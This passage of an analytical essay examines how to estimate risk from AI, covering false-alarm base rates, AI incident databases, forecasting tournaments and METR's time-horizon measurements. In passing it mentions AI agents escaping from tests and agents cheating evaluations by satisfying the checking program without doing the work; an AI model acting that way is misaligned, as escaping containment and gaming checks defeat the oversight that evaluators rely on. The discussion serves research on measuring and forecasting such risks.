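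For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for such examples themselves. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment, most of them from a few books and articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real.

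Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to devastate the crop again.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but, according to most scientists, not in people.
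- US regulators were slow to allow companies to irradiate food to kill germs, although international reviews found it safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases. Acid rain, for instance, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. They thought the evidence was still inconclusive in another third, including cancer from long-term mobile phone use. The remaining cases were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, or disputes in which critics had considered only some of the risks.

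Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms (4.5%) among 88 cases that somebody had already called false. Because these cases are not a sample of all warnings, the study mainly tests how reliable such accusations are, not how often warnings turn out to be false. The rate also depends on the denominator. The four false alarms are about 12% of the risks that Hansen and Tickner considered settled as real or false. If all the undecided cases eventually proved to be false alarms, the share of the 88 would rise to about 38%.

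The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more serious objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He was responding to an earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox welcomed the idea but thought the researchers had labeled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that a study using such criteria could find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their finding that false alarms are rare.

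Their definition also excludes panics that regulators resisted. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and 10 of the study's authors later withdrew their support for its findings. Health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner do not count the warning as a regulatory false alarm. But it was false and did harm, because many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. The definition excludes alarms about fluoridated water and about coffee causing pancreatic cancer for the same reason. The exclusion makes sense in a study of regulation, but these cases are as relevant as the four they counted to someone asking how much to trust a warning about AI.

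Food irradiation shows how long fear of a technology can last. American regulators approved irradiated bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. A World Health Organization review concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe at normal doses, but consumers remained reluctant to eat it, and opponents kept raising new concerns for decades. Whether a forecaster expects critics of a technology to be proved right will depend on whether they remember only cases where critics were right, such as tobacco and fossil fuels, or only cases where they were wrong, such as vaccines and irradiation.

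Both lists are flawed because people chose the cases after learning, or deciding, how they turned out. A usable base rate would require a list of warnings compiled when experts made them, such as every new hazard that national science academies announced in the 1970s, and a count of how many proved real. Neither *Late Lessons* nor its critics provide one. Even that list would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction, since every warning on it would concern something humanity survived.

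A false alarm may also have been worth acting on. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. The vaccination program that followed had a budget of $135 million, whereas the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people there. Counting only money, and assuming the vaccine would prevent all the losses from a pandemic like that of 1968, the program was worth starting if the probability of an epidemic was above about 3%. But the program led to some deaths, and there may have been a better option. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, and some members thought that distributing the vaccine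 at that point would take too long.

### Incidents per what?

Harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and cyberattacks, can be counted. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and misuse, had 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Like the incident reports that the state laws require, these counts need to be compared with figures on use. If the use of AI grew by more than 55% in 2025, reported incidents fell relative to use.

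The right denominator depends on the question. If each of those users also gives AI twice as many tasks, reports per task fall by 57%, which would suggest that the product is becoming safer. Total harm would still have risen, though, and a police force would have 30% more cases to investigate. For agents that escape from tests, the natural denominator is the number of hours agents spend in tests rather than the number of users, but outsiders don't know how many hours that is.

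People also disagree about what counts as an incident. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which searches the news automatically, recorded 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. By early December 2026, the OECD monitor contained about 19,565 incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm).

The monitor's total means little by itself, as its entries for the first two days of December show. It counts as one incident an attack in which AI tools were used to break into Canadian government networks and compromise 125,000 documents. It also counts as one incident a set of fake photographs that started a rumor about two South Korean actors dating. The hazards include the Greek prime minister's advice to students about fake videos and Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, which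 were remarks in speeches and interviews and involved no action by an AI system.

The total is unsuitable as evidence for the warnings because it includes them. If people become more worried about AI and say so in public, the monitor will record more hazards, and the count will rise even if AI is causing no more harm.

The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator reflects journalists' interests, so a year of heavy reporting on AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without making anyone safer. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are taking up a larger proportion of the coverage and others a smaller one. A theme's share can fall while its number of reports grows. If reports about privacy rise from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 200, their share falls from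 20% to 15% even though their number has increased by half.

Because both collections depend on the news, they miss whatever journalists don't hear about, such as a fraud whose victim never realizes that AI was involved, or a failure that a company doesn't disclose. They can also grow just because newspapers take more interest in AI, and Time magazine attributes part of the rise in the AI Incident Database to increased media attention. The database merges reports of the same event into one incident, so a widely covered failure counts only once. Its figures for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. If late reports are still arriving, the most recent year's count will be too low.

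The rising incident counts make it very hard to maintain that AI misuse is rare or hypothetical, and a sudden cluster of serious incidents of one kind would deserve attention regardless of how much AI is used. But the counts are weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, and even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Choosing a class fairly

Forecasters have to choose a reference class, and the most useful precaution against abusing that choice is to pick the classes, and give reasons for them, before looking up the base rates. Someone who looks up the rates first can find a reason to prefer the class with the convenient answer. The reasons should concern how the harm would happen. Leaks from virus laboratories are a sensible comparison for AI agents that escape from tests, because in both cases people are trying to contain something that can spread. They are a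 poor comparison for AI-assisted fraud, which doesn't involve a failure of containment.

It also helps to use several reference classes and publish the whole range along with any average. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction run from 0.0004% to 7%, depending on the comparison. Reporting that range is less satisfying than reporting "4%", but more honest. Anyone who reports an average should say which kind it is and what the weights are. Freitas-Groff published his spreadsheet so that readers could change his weights. Forecasters should also separate numbers that somebody counted, such as extinct species, from numbers that somebody made up, such as the weight on each class. Titotal recommends tracking this difference whenever an estimate mixes the two.

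The last step is to compare the range with the threshold for action. Every average for extinction in the table is below 10%, so someone who would act only above that level does not need to decide which class is best. Someone with a threshold of 2% would act on the arithmetic mean for the species class but not on the geometric mean. They should say that their decision depends on which mean they use, and look for evidence about whether AI systems compete with people for resources the way a new species does.

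## What forecasters' track records can and cannot show

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can differ by a factor of thousands depending on the reference class used, so it is natural to ask whose judgment has been good in the past. Two obvious groups to consider are subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. In 2022, their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. Researchers can now compare the two groups' accuracy on some short-range forecasts that have since resolved, but not on anything like extinction.

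### How to grade a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an average of 0.081 for superforecasters on one large set of questions and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in the comparison.

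The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. For the same forecast of 80%:

ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if the event happens, and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it doesn't

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio measures how strongly the outcomes favor one forecaster over the other.

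Under both the Brier and log scoring rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rules differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, her Brier score for that forecast is 1, the worst possible. Her log score is minus infinity, and her average log score stays there however well she forecasts later.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this penalty pushes forecasters who are unsure about a rare danger towards the top of their range. That is only partly right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best answer under the log score is the average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards the average, and suggest that a median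 might be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". But the rule has not distorted her forecast, because 0.5% is the probability she should use when deciding on a precaution.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology forecast threats to humanity. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting competition that the US intelligence agencies funded. Its questions were mostly about geopolitics, and their answers were known soon after the forecasts.

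Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage the organizers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the others had written. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

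All participants answered questions about extinction and about catastrophe, which meant that one in ten people alive, or more, would die within five years. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, they rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting what the others would say.

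The table gives median estimates for 2100. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
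| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that experts don't simply give higher figures for every rare disaster, a possibility Karger had considered. The two groups agree where millions of years of data exist, but disagree where there is little data and people have to rely on judgment.

The experts and superforecasters also agreed more about AI's progress than about its consequences. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

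Four months of argument changed very few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the answer. To support this explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

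The first of those findings proves little. Someone who thinks, perhaps with good reason, that the danger will come only from much more capable systems will also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The second finding is more damaging because it suggests that the worried participants mistook their own circle's opinion for the field's.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed this out, along with dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually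 open to strange ideas. Nobody tested that, but the experts' 3% estimate reflects only the roughly half who stayed.

Karger acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get reliable answers about very small probabilities from either group. Most research on good forecasting uses questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%. His institute also ran the survey in which asking the question differently cut the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of more than 500,000.

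### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

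That is a real achievement, but two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, each did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

People who expect AI's steep trends to continue can take only a little encouragement from this. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Trend extrapolation also cannot help forecast human extinction, because there is no past trend to extend.

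The institute wanted to know whether accurate forecasters tend to share a view of the long-term risks. So far they don't, since the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero.

A modest link between skill and opinion on these questions could exist without showing up in this result, because the participants' scores were close together and, over 38 questions, much of the difference between two people is luck. For now, though, neither side can cite the tournament's most accurate forecasters as support. People will be tempted to do so anyway. One reader of the tournament's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding records, including a team called Samotsvety, put the risk from AI above the average superforecaster's figure, but conceded that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might explain why it stood out.

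### What four surprises prove

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
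|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

How strongly do these results favor the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'? If the four surprises were independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

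2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely would now be more than 98% confident in the experts' view. But if a single surprise produced all four results, only one likelihood ratio, about 2.5, should be counted, and that person should be about 72% confident.

The truth is in between, and probably nearer the lower figure. The same general improvement in language models raised the scores on all three tests and then led to the gold medals, so a superforecaster who underestimated that improvement in 2022 was bound to miss on all four questions.

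The rest of the record is also evidence against 65 to 1. On clean energy, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. On both clean energy and AI, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This habit made their forecasts better on clean energy and worse on AI, and a person could have it without knowing much about either field.

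The experts' advantage, however large, is in forecasting how fast AI improves. Judging the danger takes a further step, and the tournament provides a direct way to check how much that step matters. In a survey afterwards, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI with human breadth had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So faster progress would make the superforecasters considerably more worried than they were in 2022. But a sixfold gap remained even when both groups assumed the same progress, so mathematics test scores could not resolve that disagreement.

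### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates?

A longer record might help, because enough forecasts of rare events should show whether the experts habitually overstate rare dangers or the superforecasters habitually understate them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no realistic record could show this, but they base that claim on a thought experiment.

Suppose two forecasters, Fiona and George, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Fiona always knows the true probability and states it. George knows it too, but he never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that Fiona has the better average score.

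The numbers are so large because Fiona and George differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Her average log score is better than his by about 0.000025, but scores vary by several tenths from one question to the next because some events are much harder to predict than others.

But in this calculation Fiona and George answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from who happened to get the harder ones. Tournaments usually give the same questions to people they want to compare. Fiona and George would then score the same on 99 questions out of 100, and those questions would add no noise to the comparison.

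That leaves the rare events, with a true chance p below 1%. When such an event doesn't happen, Fiona's log score beats George's by about 0.01 − p. When it does happen, she loses to him by ln(0.01/p), which is usually far more, but this seldom occurs. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1%, her gain per rare question is about 0.0025, and the variance of the gain is also about 0.0025. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, her expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives:

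rare questions needed ≈ 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

This assumes the total follows a bell curve. Fiona's losses are rare and large, so her real chance with 1,100 questions is nearer 93%, and 1,400 would be safer. If only one question in a hundred is about a rare event, George and Fiona need to answer roughly 100,000 questions in total, about a thousandth of the original figure. With the Brier score, they need about 80,000 instead of a trillion.

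Track records can still show whether forecasters exaggerate the probability of rare events, provided that everyone answers the same questions and the organizers choose questions about rare events. A set of 1,100 questions is large but not unreasonable. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a test of 1,417 questions about past events, which AI systems answer using only a fixed collection of documents. Human volunteers would tire long before finishing that many questions, but a research group could assemble a test of that size on bank failures, coups and dam collapses.

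Real forecasters would still be harder to tell apart than Fiona and George. Liptay and colleagues' test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, whereas George's habit worsens his score by about 0.00003 on each rare question. That difference is detectable only because he and Fiona agree perfectly about everything else, which no two real people do. Smaller exaggerations also take more questions to detect. If George never gave a probability below 0.1%, detecting his exaggeration would take about 11,000 questions about events rarer than that. The questions would also have to be independent. A thousand questions about bank failures in the same financial crisis are closer to one independent question than to a thousand.

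None of this solves the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections is no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings. Someone who passed a forecasting test on dam collapses would deserve more trust about dams, and probably about bridges, but nobody knows how much more they would deserve about superintelligent AI.

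Track records cannot show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is more accurate. For the evidence to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1, humanity would have to survive about 110 dangers comparable to AI, each for as long as the forecasts cover, and there are not that many comparable dangers.

### A panel that answers every month

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public, since June 2025. Frequent surveys with near-term questions build up a track record much faster than one tournament can.

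Forecasts can also go out of date within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

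In less than three weeks, one model had produced more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months. Progress on this measure comes in jumps because it depends on when companies release models, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about May and still be roughly right about December. But this miss, like those of 2022, was an underestimate.

People who still cite superforecasters as doubters of AI progress are relying on opinions from 2022, which the superforecasters seem to have revised since. Superforecasters and experts both rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably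 by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

Most of these forecasters remained optimistic about AI's effects even after sharply raising their predictions of its progress. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts predicted that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. They may still see a worrying chance of disaster, since a person can expect a good outcome and also put the chance of extinction at 5%.

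Some of LEAP's questions are hard to interpret. According to an early report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was.

The difference can be large. Adapting titotal's example, suppose an expert really does think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognize it if it comes, and 20% to report it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the panel's vote is:

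0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Anyone who read the forecaster's answer as a probability would think she was much more confident of rapid progress than she is. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that load dishwashers, so people who expected less progress than that had no suitable option.

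The institute corrected the wording but defended the design, because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, while anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and grade the question. Karger also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that it does not discredit the rest of the report. The institute's defense is reasonable, but if respondents misunderstand a gradable question, the score accurately measures the wrong thing. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and putting the gradable question next to it.

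The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a milder form of the same problem. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects that agreement in 2050 if it comes at all. The superforecasters' corresponding date is 2047. The survey did ask for a probability this time, but it still asked about the panel's agreement, which skeptical members could withhold for years after the technology arrived.

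### An epidemic forecast overtaken by events

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasters said in advance how a surprise about AI's abilities would change their estimates.

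The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or about one every 330 years. The median rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years, on the assumption that AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. An expert who stands by both answers should therefore have raised her estimate fivefold.

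An expert who says beforehand which AI capabilities would be signs of danger might not stand by her answer. People thought less of chess as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory. Similarly, an expert could decide that troubleshooting experiments on paper is a smaller part of making a weapon than she had assumed. That may be a sensible correction or an excuse, but because she gave her answer beforehand, other people can at least see that she changed it and ask why.

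The experts also thought that precautions would reduce the danger. In another scenario, AI lets half of a group of non-experts make a live influenza virus, and the median risk rises to 1.25%. It falls back to 0.4% if AI companies protect their models against users who try to bypass the safeguards and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A government that accepted these figures would have good reason to adopt the precautions even if it doubted everything the same experts said about extinction.

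AI crossed the threshold earlier than the experts predicted, but that doesn't show whether they were right that crossing it makes an epidemic five times as likely. Their track record will probably never settle that question. Even a hundred years without such an epidemic would favor a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only about 3.4 to 1.

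## Whether growing capability means growing danger

Like most arguments from AI's progress, the biosecurity experts' forecast was based on inferring harm from what AI can do. Researchers measure AI's abilities fairly well with tests, but they know much less about how often better test results lead to harm.

METR's graph of time horizons is the best known of these measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who describes the graph as many people's "first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a lot. People who post the graph often mean that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Others use it to argue that AI will soon be dangerous, but that conclusion needs further premises.

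### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the answer.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, METR relies on estimates.
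3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by satisfying the checking program without doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The curve has this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

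chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

For a model with a 2-hour horizon and a k of 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a 2-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an 8-hour task. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. An AI with that horizon has about an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

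*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the earlier estimate, a doubling every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. The choice between the two rates matters a great deal for extrapolation:

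horizon after m months = 27 hours × 2^(m / doubling time)

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is almost seven weeks of work and 90 hours is a little over two. After two years, the faster rate gives well over a year of work and the slower one about seven weeks.

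Individual measurements are too noisy to settle which rate is right. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but it had changed the tasks by then.

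Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon in February was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A rise from 12 hours to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months. But if the true February figure was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was under four months, and if it was 66 hours, horizons have shrunk. Claims of an acceleration or slowdown based on one new model therefore mostly reflect noise.

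### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, whereas most employees draw on years of knowledge about a project and its people. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. It therefore denies that an AI with an 8-hour time horizon could automate all jobs.

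Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap between the time horizons people extrapolate from METR's graph and AI's performance on work inside OpenAI and Google. Using figures the two companies published, he finds that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap that large makes the graph a poor description of office work, but it affects the trend less. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon on real work about a year and a half after reaching it on METR's tasks. This assumes the ratio stays constant, but Naam says it is growing. If he is right, the delay will lengthen, though he relies partly on OpenAI's figures from June to October, which is a short period.

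The second criticism is that METR mostly tests work with checkable answers. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can check the result. Models are therefore likely to improve faster at coding and mathematics than at, say, choosing what to research. METR replies that its 2025 study found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons differed greatly between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

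METR has also begun to test judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But the best models' test designs have improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so a forecast that assumes this weakness will last would be risky.

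Human working times are the third weak point. METR (2026) said in January that it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or longer. It also counts only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. One plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

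The doubling time is more reliable because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and has asked METR for the data to check.

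A subtler problem is that doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

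Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. If Lewis is right, "AI capability is growing exponentially" is a statement about a particular scale. This matters less for judging danger than it may seem, because people who fear a cyberattack need to know whether AI can carry one out, and that question doesn't require a scale for general capability.

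The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found in its own cybersecurity tests that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. This supports METR's trend and is more closely tied to a specific harm, cyberattacks, though the institute describes the tests as narrow.

### Faster progress, slower growth in chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested for acceleration more formally in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It examined four measures: its own Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and the coding benchmark WeirdML. It used the logarithm of the time horizon so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line.

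The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data on each measure and checked how well each predicted the following six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the test. This guards against the common mistake of trusting a curve because it fits past data, since a flexible curve can fit closely and still predict badly.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning-model line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth.

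WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

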